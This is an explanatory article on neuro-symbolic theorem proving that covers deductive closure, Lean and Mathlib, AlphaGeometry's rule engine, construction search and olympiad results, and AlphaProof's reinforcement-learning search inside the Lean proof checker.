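# Neural proposal and symbolic deduction: AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and reasoning without given axioms

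## Axioms, deduction and search

In neuro-symbolic theorem proving, a neural network proposes steps and a second program, which follows fixed rules, carries them out or checks them. The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model adds points to a diagram and a rule engine deduces what follows, and AlphaProof, which learns by trial and error inside a proof checker. In 2024, AlphaProof and the second version of AlphaGeometry together reached a silver medallist's score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) that this took several days of computing.

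Before AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof could prove anything, people had to define the objects, choose the axioms and decide which steps of deduction to allow.

### A closure worked out by hand

An axiom is a statement assumed without proof. An inference rule lets us derive a new statement from certain earlier ones. An axiom system is a fixed list of axioms and inference rules from which all other results must be derived.

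Take four straight lines in a plane, a, b, c and d, and three facts about them: a is parallel to b, b is parallel to c, and c is perpendicular to d. In symbols, a ∥ b, b ∥ c and c ⊥ d. Then add two rules, in which x, y and z stand for any lines:

- Rule P: if x ∥ y and y ∥ z, then x ∥ z.
- Rule Q: if x ∥ y and y ⊥ z, then x ⊥ z.

We now apply the rules until they yield nothing new. Rule P turns a ∥ b and b ∥ c into a ∥ c. Rule Q turns b ∥ c and c ⊥ d into b ⊥ d, and then turns a ∥ b and b ⊥ d into a ⊥ d. Any further application produces a statement already on the list, which now has six entries. These six are the deductive closure of the facts under the two rules, meaning the facts themselves and everything the rules can derive from them.

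A computer reaches this closure instantly because four lines and two relations allow only 32 statements. The closure also lacks some obvious truths. For example, it doesn't include "b is parallel to a", because neither rule reverses the order of the lines in a statement, so deriving it requires another rule.

Adding rules is risky, though. A rule is sound if it never leads from true statements to a false one. P and Q are both sound, but the rule "if x ⊥ y and y ⊥ z, then x ⊥ z", which looks much like P, is unsound in a plane, because two lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel. Adding this rule can let false statements into the closure, even if one applies it carefully.

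A proof shows, step by step, how a statement in the closure follows from the axioms. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) cites the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Hardly anyone writes proofs this way, and Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article whose proofs kept strictly to Hilbert's system.

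### Why checking is easy and finding is hard

We verify the proof that a ⊥ d by checking that each of its two steps applies its rule correctly. This takes no ingenuity, and the work grows with the length of the proof. Checking is extremely simple in Metamath, a formal system whose only rule is to substitute expressions for variables. A program of a few hundred lines can verify Metamath proofs, which is one reason Polu and Sutskever (2020) chose the system for their experiments at OpenAI in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*.

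Their example of the difficulty of finding a proof is 3 + 2 = 5. Metamath's library defines 4 as 3 + 1 and 5 as 4 + 1. A natural first step is to apply the theorem that two things equal to the same third thing are equal to each other. The goal supplies the two things, 3 + 2 and 5, but not the third. The library's proof uses 4 + 1, which leaves two smaller goals. The first, 4 + 1 = 5, is the definition of 5, and the second, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1, takes a few more steps of the same kind. But 6 − 1 would also have been a legal choice, as would 500 ÷ 100 and infinitely many other expressions.

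In geometry the counterpart is an auxiliary construction, a new object such as an extra point that the problem does not mention but the proof needs. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AlphaGeometry, describes such steps as infinite branching points in the search. Computing a closure does not help here, because rules P and Q will never draw a fifth line, however long they run.

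Even when each step has a finite number of options, the number of possible sequences soon becomes unmanageable. Polu and Sutskever's program tried up to 32 candidate steps at each goal, which can produce more than 33 million sequences of five steps. Testing their model of about 700 million parameters on roughly a thousand theorems, with four attempts at each, took around a thousand hours of GPU time.

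So the program needs good guesses, which come from the neural proposer, a trained network that suggests the next step, construction or hypothesis. The proposer is usually a language model, a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or symbol and can therefore write text, including lines of proof, one symbol at a time. The symbolic engine is a program that derives or checks statements by explicit rules and has no learned component. Even if nine in ten of the proposer's suggestions are wrong, they waste time but don't make the results incorrect, as long as the engine's rules are sound.

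Provers need tree search because unproductive steps can take a great deal of time. The statement to prove is the root of a tree, each candidate step is a branch, and the search decides which branch to extend next. Chess and Go programs work this way, including DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself board games using a network that suggests moves and scores positions. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, explain why proofs are harder to search than games. The number of possible steps is unlimited, so the program can only sample from them. A step may split one goal into several that must all be proved, whereas a game program can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies. A bad step may also leave a goal that cannot be proved but that the program keeps working on, whereas a weak move in Go need not lose the game. Their search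 scores a step by multiplying the estimated chances of proving each goal it creates, so two goals at 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45. For simplicity, they assume the goals are independent.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to earn more of some reward. It suits theorem proving unusually well because the reward can depend on whether a proof passes the checker, with no human marking. Polu and Sutskever compare this to Go, where the rules also determine who won and a program can generate its own practice games.

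### Lean and Mathlib

Lean, the proof checker that matters most for what follows, is a programming language and proof assistant for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can verify. The user states a theorem, which becomes the current goal, and then changes the goals with short commands called tactics. Lample and colleagues walk through a small example, which is to prove that for natural numbers, if n ≤ m then n + k ≤ m + k.

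The tactic `induction k` replaces this goal with a starting case, n + 0 ≤ m + 0, and a step case, in which one assumes n + k ≤ m + k and has to show n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1. The starting case is the hypothesis itself, so `exact` closes it. For the step case, `rw` uses a library theorem to remove the "+ 1" from both sides. The remaining goal is the assumption, so `exact` closes it too, which completes the proof.

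As tactics run, they build a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that term. Tactics sometimes produce incorrect proofs, so Lample and colleagues call the kernel after each tactic. Because the kernel checks the proof, it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. Some MIT lecture notes describe the kernel as the only part that needs to be trusted and everything else, including language models, as "untrusted search". Users don't have to trust the kernel either, since they can export a proof and check it with an independent program, as Lean's chief architect, de Moura, points out in *The State of Lean* (2026).

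Few Lean proofs work directly from the axioms. They cite theorems from Mathlib, the community's library, which holds more than 266,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions by the MIT count. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics. The library and the stronger tactics keep proofs short. Polu and Sutskever estimate that a Metamath proof is 10 to 20 times as long as its informal original, and a Lean proof one to three times as long.

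Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Language models have made it faster. In February 2026, Taylor, a mathematician with limited programming experience and about ten hours of Lean classes, began working with a collaborator to translate their research papers into Lean using language models. They finished two within a month.

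### Deduction and induction

All of this is deduction: if the premises are true and the rules are sound, the conclusion is true, and no later discovery can upset it. Induction runs from observations to a rule that would explain them. (Proof by induction, as in the Lean example, is deduction in spite of its name.)

An old puzzle shows the gap between spotting a pattern and proving it. Suppose we join every pair of points on a circle with a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same point, and count the regions inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests that the number doubles each time, but six points give 31. The first five counts supported the doubling rule without establishing it, and they fitted infinitely many other rules equally well. The correct rule can be deduced. Each line adds one region and so does each crossing, so the count is always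 one plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. For six points that is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

This solution is seldom available outside mathematics. Nesterov notes that truth in the natural sciences depends on believing that somebody did an experiment correctly, and so in the end on the consensus of scientists. Deduction from observed facts has the same weakness. If a surveyor reported the three facts about lines a to d and got b ∥ c wrong, a ⊥ d may well be false even though every step towards it is valid, and a proof checker cannot detect this. Finding the rules behind a set of observations, rather than drawing consequences from rules one already holds, is called theory induction.

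### Provers before AlphaGeometry

Computers have proved geometry theorems since early spring 1959, when a program of some 20,000 instructions running on an IBM 704 proved its first (Gelernter, Hansen and Loveland, *Empirical explorations of the geometry theorem machine*, 1960). The program later solved problems from school textbooks and examinations. Auxiliary constructions remained the obstacle for decades, and programmers handled them with hand-written rules of thumb.

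The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsun avoided this search. He was sent to work at a computer manufacturer during the Cultural Revolution and, according to *Selected Works of Wen-Tsun Wu* (2008), was struck by the machines' power and began applying them to mathematics. Wu's method, published in 1978, gives every point coordinates, turns the hypotheses into polynomial equations and uses them to eliminate the dependent coordinates from the conclusion. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, apart from degenerate cases that the procedure lists. The method can in principle decide any geometric statement of equality type, but it can need enormous time and memory, and it gives no proof that a person could read.

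Deductive databases, from around 2000, do give readable proofs. They compute a closure, as in the toy example, using about 75 geometric rules. Baeta and Quaresma note in *Towards a geometry deductive database prover* (2023) that these databases cannot decide every question, and that how much they prove depends on the rules chosen.

Polu and Sutskever's GPT-f introduced language models to automated theorem proving. It proved 56% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, up from 21% for the previous best program. HyperTree Proof Search proved 65%, and 83% after its model trained further on its own attempts at those same theorems.

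### Two disputes

People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether reasoning needs a separate symbolic part. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized relying on neural networks alone, regards AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as leading successes of combining them with symbolic methods. In *AlphaGeometry2*, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis stress that the core of the geometry system is a symbolic prover of the sort that people have built since the late 1950s. The opposing view is that the symbolic engine is a temporary aid, and that a large enough network can learn to carry out the deductions itself in ordinary language, with a checker as an optional addition.

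The other dispute concerns problems for which nobody has supplied the axioms. Trinh and colleagues write that carrying AlphaGeometry's method to a new field requires, among other things, a working implementation of the field's objects and definitions and a symbolic engine that operates on them. A scientist with a table of noisy measurements has neither, nor does a player dropped into a game with unknown rules. An optimist would still have a network propose laws and a program test them against the data, but this test is much weaker. Lean's kernel can certify a proof permanently, while a law that fits every measurement so far may still fail on a later one, as the doubling rule did.

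## AlphaGeometry: a language model adds points and a rule engine deduces

Plane geometry has had agreed axioms for more than two thousand years. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues published in January 2024, pairs a symbolic geometry engine with a language model that learned to make auxiliary constructions by training on the engine's own proofs.

### One point at a time

The simplest example is a theorem taught in school. The task is to prove that if sides AB and AC of triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal.

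The engine starts with its one premise, AB = AC, and computes the closure, which does not contain the goal. The language model then receives the problem as a line of text and adds a construction, "D is the midpoint of BC". This tells the engine that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line. On its second run, the engine finds that triangles ABD and ACD have three equal pairs of sides, since AB = AC, BD = DC and AD belongs to both. So the angles ABD and ACD are equal, and because D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C. The goal is now in the closure, and the program stops. If it were not, the model would have added another point, with the midpoint now part of its input, and the two programs would have kept alternating for up to 16 rounds.

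The model asserts nothing about angles. Every segment has a midpoint, so adding D cannot make a false theorem provable.

This example simplifies what the program does. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the engine in *Newclid* and found that its ready-made construction for an isosceles triangle already supplied the equal angles along with the equal sides. A more realistic example is the theorem that a triangle's three altitudes, the lines from each corner perpendicular to the opposite side, meet at one point. Let H be the point where two of them meet, so that BH ⊥ AC and CH ⊥ AB. The goal is to prove that AH ⊥ BC.

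The engine exhausts its rules in about a fiftieth of a second without reaching the goal. The program then requests two suggestions from the language model, which proposes the meeting point of two circles, with a score of −1.19, and the point E where AC meets BH, with a score of −1.10. The score reflects the probability the model assigns to the text of each suggestion, and the program tries the higher-scoring point, E, first. Once E is in the diagram, the engine can deduce that the right-angled triangles AEB and HEC are similar. The resulting side ratios show that triangles BEC and AEH are also similar, which gives AH ⊥ BC.

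Harder problems need several added points, and the best first point may not have the highest score. AlphaGeometry therefore uses a beam search. After each round it keeps the 512 highest-scoring sequences of constructions and draws 32 continuations from each. Four GPUs ran copies of the language model, while a pool of 10,000 CPUs, shared across all the test problems, ran the rule engine.

### Rules about points

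The engine describes everything in terms of points. A line is a pair of points, and a statement is a relation, called a predicate, applied to points. The original language has nine predicates. Seven cover equal segments, perpendicular lines, parallel lines, points on one line, points on one circle, equal angles and equal ratios, and the other two set an angle or a ratio to a fixed value.

The first half of the engine is a deductive database of the kind that geometers had used since about 2000. Each of its rules has the form

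Q(x) ← P₁(x), …, Pₖ(x)

where x stands for some points and Q and the Ps are predicates. It reads "if all the Ps hold of these points, then so does Q". Logicians call this a definite Horn clause. It allows any number of conditions joined by "and", but only one conclusion, with no "or" and no "not". An "or" in the conclusion would force the program to consider separate cases. With Horn clauses, each step adds a fact and never withdraws one, so the closure comes out the same whatever the order in which the program applies its rules.

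Most of the engine's work is finding the points that fit a rule. In the worst case, the original engine's search for similar triangles grows with the eighth power of the number of points, which is over 25 billion combinations for 20 points. Symmetry adds more work because the same fact can be written in several ways, such as "AB = CD" and "DC = BA". AlphaGeometry stores its facts in a graph with these symmetries built in, so it needs no separate rules for them.

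### Equations about angles and ratios

Olympiad proofs often include steps like concluding that two angles are equal because each adds up to a right angle with the same third angle. The geometric rules cover only a few such steps, so Trinh and colleagues extended an existing algebraic method to form the second half of the engine, which turns facts about angles, ratios and distances into linear equations.

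Each line AB gets a variable s(AB) for its direction, the angle it makes with the horizontal. An angle between two lines is the difference of their directions, so ∠ABC = ∠XYZ becomes s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ). Parallel lines have equal directions, and the directions of perpendicular lines differ by 90°. These relations hold up to multiples of 180°, since turning a line by 180° about a point on it gives the same line. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so AB:CD = EF:GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

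To see the algebra at work, take five unknowns and three equations, a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e. The letters might be the logarithms of five lengths. We move everything to one side and write down the coefficients:

| Equation | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b = b − c | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d − c = a − d | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| b − c = c − e | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

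Gaussian elimination adds multiples of one row to another until each unknown depends on as few others as possible. Adding the first row to the second gives 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, which means −2b + 2d = 0, so b = d. Substituting d for b in the third equation gives c = 0.5d + 0.5e, and the first equation then gives a = 1.5d − 0.5e, so a, b and c now depend only on d and e.

The program next searches the unknowns for pairs that are equal and for pairs with equal differences. It finds b = d, although none of the three equations contains both b and d. If the letters are logarithms of lengths, two of the five segments are equally long, which may satisfy the conditions of a geometric rule. The program adds the rules' conclusions as new rows and alternates between the algebra and the rules until neither produces anything new. This takes from a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors.

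The derivation of b = d did not use the third equation. A step called traceback identifies such unused equations by solving an optimization problem for the smallest set of equations that yields a given result. Without traceback, proofs would contain much irrelevant material. It also makes the training data possible.

### Training data from random diagrams

Few geometry proofs existed in a form that a program could learn from, so DeepMind had the engine generate them. A sampler first builds a random diagram one object at a time, for instance by adding a point on a line or the centre of a circle, because premises chosen all at once could contradict each other. The engine then deduces every statement it can from the premises. For each statement, traceback follows the steps backwards to find the premises its proof uses. The result is a theorem with its proof, produced without anyone having to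 pose the problem.

The engine could have found all the proofs so far alone. To get examples with constructions, Trinh and colleagues look for premises that a proof needs but its statement does not, which they call the dependency difference. Suppose a random diagram contains triangle ABC, the points D and E where two altitudes meet the sides, and the point H where those altitudes cross. The closure includes AH ⊥ BC, and its proof uses D and E. But the statement mentions only A, B, C and H, and H can be defined without D and E. Trinh and colleagues therefore move D and E out of the premises and into the proof, which now begins by constructing them.

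The symbolic engine did not have to construct the auxiliary points, because the sampler had already placed them in the diagram at random. The language model learns to restore points that have been removed from a diagram, and on a new problem it adds points that the problem doesn't mention.

DeepMind sampled nearly a billion sets of premises on 100,000 processors over 72 hours. This produced about 500 million proofs, or 100 million after duplicates were removed. About 9 million of those contained at least one construction. Because traceback alone had left in many unnecessary constructions, a further check discards added points one group at a time and reruns the engine. The longest proof has 247 steps, but only about one in 2,000 is longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the olympiad problems. None of the test problems appeared among the generated proofs.

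The language model is small, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 words and symbols. It first trained on all 100 million examples to write complete proofs, then trained further on the 9 million with constructions. Applying this method to another field would require a sampler of random premises and a traceback procedure, as well as the definitions and symbolic engine mentioned earlier.

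### Thirty olympiad problems

To test AlphaGeometry, Trinh and colleagues collected geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) since 2000 and translated by hand those that their language could express. The resulting set, IMO-AG-30, has 30 problems because three of the 27 contest problems were split in two. Unless the table notes otherwise, AlphaGeometry was trained on the full data and searched with a beam size of 512.

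| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method | 10 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Rules and algebra | 14 |
| Rules and algebra, with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules and algebra, with hand-written heuristics for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining on all the proofs | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning on proofs with constructions | 23 |
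| AlphaGeometry with 20% of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry with a beam of 8 | 21 |

The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of these problems, counting partial scores as fractions of a problem. The comparison with AlphaGeometry is only rough, because it gets no partial credit and starts from a translated statement of each problem.

Adding algebra to the deduction rules raised the number of problems solved from 7 to 14, and adding the language model raised it to 25. When GPT-4, a far larger model trained on much broader data, supplied the constructions instead, the total was only 15. A plausible reason is that a construction is good only if this particular engine can use it. The run without pretraining supports this explanation. Its model trained only on proofs with constructions, not on the tens of millions of purely deductive ones, and it solved four fewer problems than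 the full system, even though the model does not write deductions during the search.

AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with any one of three reductions: training on a fifth of the data, using a beam one sixty-fourth the size, or searching only two rounds deep. The hand-written heuristics solved 18, using 250 processors for an hour and a half on each problem.

The score of 10 for Wu's method counts the problems it finished within 48 hours using an existing program. Sicca and colleagues note that a later study found it could solve 15. They also point to a second test of 231 problems from textbooks, regional contests and famous theorems, where AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the hand-written heuristics solved 92.2%. The language model's advantage was 6.5 percentage points on this set, which they regard as more representative, compared with 23 on the olympiad problems.

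But the second set is mostly easier, and the heuristics had already solved all but 18 of its problems. AlphaGeometry solved all but three of those. The overlap with the training data is a more serious concern, since nearly 20 problems from the same collection appeared among the synthetic theorems. The olympiad set has no such overlap, so it is better evidence that the model contributes something. It is less clear that this contribution requires a neural network, since later solvers do not use one, including the solver by Duan, Liang and colleagues in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*.

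Traceback also showed that the proof of a 2004 contest problem never used the premise that a point O was the midpoint of BC, so the translated theorem holds more generally. The original problem also requires another point, P, to lie between B and C, which the more general version doesn't guarantee.

### How far to trust the proofs

Evan Chen, who coaches the US olympiad team, graded AlphaGeometry's solutions to the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 and 2015 and recommended full marks. In Google DeepMind's January 2024 announcement, *AlphaGeometry*, he praised the solutions for having a "machine-verifiable structure" while using angles and similar triangles as students do.

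Sicca and colleagues found the verification less complete than this suggests. The released program comes with a file of rules, but some steps rely on rules that appear only in its 16,000 lines of code. These cover things people tend to overlook, such as that perpendicular lines meet at 90°. The printed proofs did not always name the rule used in a step.

The program also relies on a diagram with coordinates. It measures angles between whole lines, which do not distinguish the two angles at a crossing, so before it declares two triangles similar it must check in the diagram whether their corners run in the same direction, clockwise or counterclockwise. In the published proof of a 2009 problem, an added point D is one of the two points where two circles meet. The program picked one at random without recording which, and two steps of the proof are false for the other point.

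The theorem is still true, since a prover can choose whichever point works, but the printed proof omits a condition it needs. AlphaGeometry has no counterpart to Lean's kernel, so its proofs are only as reliable as its rules, its diagram checks and the code that combines them. The rebuilt engine and AlphaGeometry 2 both list the orientation checks as explicit conditions.

### AlphaGeometry 2

DeepMind used a stronger version of AlphaGeometry for the 2024 olympiad. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes changes to nearly every part of the system.

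Problems written in the language can now be to find the size of an angle or a ratio, not only to prove a statement. The language can also express sums of several lengths or angles, and the condition that a point stays on a fixed circle while another point moves. It also covers problems whose diagrams one cannot draw step by step. For example, suppose that I is the centre of the inscribed circle of triangle ABC and that IA = 2IB. The triangle determines I, so the extra condition restricts the triangle, and there is no general method for drawing it. The program places the points roughly and adjusts their coordinates until all the conditions hold. It found diagrams this way for 43 of 44 problems, each within an hour.

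The original engine could not represent two points with the same coordinates, but the later version can. Suppose that lines a and b meet at X, and we want to show that X lies on a circle. This can be hard to prove directly. The language model can instead add X′, the point where line a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X and X′ are both the intersection of a and b, so they are the same point and X lies on the circle.

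The new engine is also over 300 times faster. On 25 problems that it could not solve alone, the average time to compute the closure fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. Part of the gain came from rewriting the core in a faster programming language, and part from a better way to find similar triangles. The program now gives each triangle a label that depends only on its shape, so two triangles with the same label are similar. It also dropped its rules about parallel and perpendicular lines, since the algebra already derives those facts.

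The faster engine generated a larger training set of about 300 million theorems from diagrams up to twice the size. Half of the proofs contain constructions, compared with 9% before. The language models build on Google's Gemini and have up to 3.3 billion parameters. Besides the problem, their input lists what the engine has already proved, what it could prove if the goal were true, and what else holds in the diagram.

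The formal language made little difference to the model's performance. When Chervonyi and colleagues translated all the training data into English, a model of the same size solved just as many problems. They also tested whether their models could write whole proofs without the engine. Most of the steps were valid, but the models produced no complete proofs.

The system still depends heavily on search. With only the most probable suggestion for each problem, the models solved just 2 of the 26 problems that need constructions, and with 32 varied suggestions they solved 9. The full system runs several searches in parallel, some deep and narrow, others shallow and wide, and each adds the facts it proves about the original diagram to a shared store. A single search of the original kind solved 38 of 50 IMO problems, and the combined searches solved 42.

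At the 2024 contest, the geometry problem required a proof that two angles add up to 180°. The system added one point, E, on the line through B and the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle, with ∠AEB = 90°. This created the similar triangles needed for the proof. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system took 19 seconds once people had translated the problem. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose that year's problems, gave the solution full marks.

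### What the percentages measure

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems (83%) and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 (84%), but these scores come from different tests. The 30 problems are those that the first system's language could express. The 50 cover every geometry problem set at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2000 to 2024, whether or not either system can express it. There were 45 such problems, which became 50 after translation. On this larger set, the first AlphaGeometry solved 27 (54%) and the average gold medallist 40.9. AlphaGeometry 2 solved all of the original 30.

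The papers' figures for coverage, the share of problems that a language can express, differ for a similar reason. Trinh and colleagues put the first language's coverage at 75%, but they excluded combinatorial geometry before counting. The language covered 30 problems, which implies a total of about 40. Chervonyi and colleagues excluded nothing and included two more years of problems. By their count, the first language covers 33 of 50 problems (66%) and the new one covers 44 (88%). The first language's share fell mainly because the total grew.

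Neither figure accounts for translating the problems from English. Soon after the first version of the second paper appeared, Marcus and Davis objected that people had translated the problems by hand, and that automatic translation had succeeded on only 30 of the 50. A system starting from the English text could therefore solve at most 60%. The final version, of October 2025, reports that Gemini translated 33 of the 44 expressible problems, which raises that limit to 66%. At the 2025 olympiad, the system solved the geometry problem from its ordinary wording in 20 seconds.

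### Beyond its reach

AlphaGeometry 2 failed on eight of the 50 problems. It attempted two of these, from 2018 and 2023, which people solve with advanced techniques such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. The engine has no rules for these techniques. In principle it could solve the problems without them, but the proofs would be longer and need more added points. AlphaGeometry 2 also solved 20 of 30 harder problems that experts had nominated for the olympiad but that never appeared there.

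The other six problems cannot be written in its language. Geometric inequalities are one obstacle. The algebra handles equations between directions, which hold whichever side of a line a point falls on. To prove that one segment is longer than another, an engine has to track which points lie between others and whether a point is inside a triangle. Chervonyi and colleagues drew up several pages of rules for inequalities, including the rule that the larger angle faces the longer side, but left them out of the system. Combinatorial geometry is another obstacle because it often concerns an arbitrary number of points, n, whereas every statement in the language refers to particular named points. The language also lacks solid geometry and non-linear equations.

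The first AlphaGeometry also could not solve some much easier problems. It could not represent the length of a segment or use Pythagoras's theorem. Nor could it answer questions such as "two angles of a triangle are 50° and 60°, what is the third?", although its algebra could easily have worked out the answer. Marcus and Davis make the same complaint about AlphaGeometry 2, whose language lacks many basic concepts because olympiad problems never use them.

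People can fill such gaps by hand, though it is hard to predict which additions will help. Sicca and colleagues first gave the engine six advanced theorems, which shortened some proofs but did not help it solve any new olympiad problems. They then tested it on small exercises and found that it lacked some elementary facts about circles and did not connect a midpoint with the ratio one half. After they added those facts, the engine without the language model solved one of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry had failed to solve.

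## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning inside a proof checker

AlphaProof works in Lean and can use all of Mathlib, so it is not limited to plane geometry. Its network chooses every step of a proof, whereas AlphaGeometry's chooses only which objects to add. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the full method in November 2025.

AlphaGeometry's engine deduces consequences on its own, whereas Lean only responds to tactics, returning the remaining goals or an error after each one. Hubert and colleagues treated this exchange as a single-player game so that they could train AlphaProof with AlphaZero's methods.

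### Scoring a proof

The state of the game is the list of open goals, with the hypotheses available for each, as the text Lean prints for its users. An action is a tactic, also written as text. Each tactic earns a reward of −1. An attempt ends when no goals remain or when the computing limit is reached. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof, so a proof of five tactics in a row has a return of −5, and the shortest proof has the highest return.

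When a tactic splits a goal, Hubert and colleagues count only the longest branch towards the return. In the Lean example about n + k ≤ m + k, `induction k` left a starting case, which took one more tactic, and a step case, which took two. The return is therefore −3, with −1 for the induction and −2 for the step case, whereas adding up all four tactics would give −4.

This choice favours splits that divide the difficulty evenly. For example, it favours a tactic that splits a goal into two parts needing 7 further tactics each over one that splits it into parts needing 2 and 10.

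| Split | All tactics, including the split | Return, by longest branch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 | 13 | −11 |
| 7 and 7 | 15 | −8 |

AlphaProof ranks the even split higher, although the uneven one has the smaller total. The even split should also be easier to complete, because the program can search the two parts separately, and with six candidate tactics at each goal there are about 60 million possible sequences of ten tactics but only about 280,000 of seven.

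To work on one goal at a time, AlphaProof's software temporarily closes the others with an axiom that can prove anything. A finished proof that relied on this axiom would be worthless, so the standard Lean program checks the complete file at the end, and another command confirms that the proof relies on no axioms beyond Lean's own three.

### How much one tactic can do

A single tactic can carry out a long calculation. The second problem of the 2020 olympiad concerns real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

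(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

Hubert and colleagues print AlphaProof's solution, which has two tactics. The first cites a Mathlib theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. Because the four numbers add up to 1, they can serve as their own weights, and the theorem gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The second tactic, `nlinarith`, proves the polynomial inequality that remains. It assumes that this inequality is false, multiplies known facts together and looks for a combination that yields a contradiction. AlphaProof's network gave it hints about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a.

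The network chose the theorem and the hints, and a hand-written program did the algebra. AlphaGeometry divides the work similarly, but AlphaProof can call many such programs and must choose when to use each.

### The network and the search tree

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the first AlphaGeometry's. Its encoder reads the text of the current proof state, and the network uses the encoder's output to produce a policy and a value. The policy is a probability distribution over tactics, from which the network samples six candidates at a time. The value is an estimate of the return, that is, how many tactics the proof still needs.

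These outputs guide an AND–OR tree search. The program needs only one working tactic to prove an ordinary goal (OR), but when a tactic splits a goal, the program must prove every part (AND). The search runs repeated simulations. Each simulation goes down the tree to an unexplored state, gets six tactics and a value from the network, and runs the tactics in Lean. It discards tactics that fail and merges those that lead to the same state, then passes the value back up the path for later simulations to use.

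At each OR state on the way down, the program follows the tactic with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1)

Here N(a) is the number of times the search has already followed tactic a from this state, and N is the sum of these counts over all tactics from the state. Q(a) is 0.99^(T − 1), where T is the estimated number of tactics left, so a tactic that should finish the proof at once has Q = 1. The factor c grows slowly with the number of visits. P(a) is the policy's probability for the tactic, raised to the power 1/200.

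Suppose the search has made 100 visits to a state. It has followed tactic A 60 times, with an estimated 8 steps remaining afterwards, and tactic B once, with an estimated 20 remaining. With DeepMind's settings c is about 0.032, and we can treat P as 1. Then A scores 0.932 + 0.005 = 0.937 and B scores 0.826 + 0.160 = 0.986. The search tries B next, although B's estimate is worse, because it has followed B only once. If the second visit leaves the estimate unchanged, B's score drops to about 0.935 and the search returns to A.

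Treating P as 1 does little harm because the exponent flattens the probabilities, turning 50% into 0.997 and 1% into 0.977. The policy therefore influences the search mainly through the tactics it generates, and hardly at all through the probabilities it assigns them.

Six tactics may not include the one the proof needs, so a state that is visited often gets another six, the first time after about 2,150 visits under DeepMind's settings. When a goal has split into parts, the program first works on the part that looks hardest, because time spent on the others is wasted if that part has no proof. It passes the value of the worst part back up the tree, which matches the definition of the return.

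AlphaProof keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and doesn't commit to any step until it has a complete proof. It can do this because it has no opponent and Lean can restore any earlier state exactly. A Go program, by contrast, has to commit to a move and then deal with the reply.

### Three stages of training

DeepMind first trained the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text. DeepMind removed all Lean code from this material to keep out formal proofs of test problems.

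The network next trained on about 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib, each made up of a state from a human-written proof and the tactic its author used there. From these pairs, it learned Lean's syntax and began learning to estimate how many steps a proof still needs. This stage took about 10 TPU days, where a TPU day is one day of computation on one of Google's AI chips.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, which needed far more formal statements than Mathlib could provide. A Go program can start every practice game from the same empty board, but a prover needs a new statement each time. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate problems written in ordinary language into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. To improve this model, the researchers had it translate problems that already had a formal version. A small version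 of AlphaProof then tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the existing one, and the translations that passed became new training examples.

The translator produced about 80 million formal versions of about 1 million problems. This took roughly 100,000 TPU days, more than the reinforcement learning that followed.

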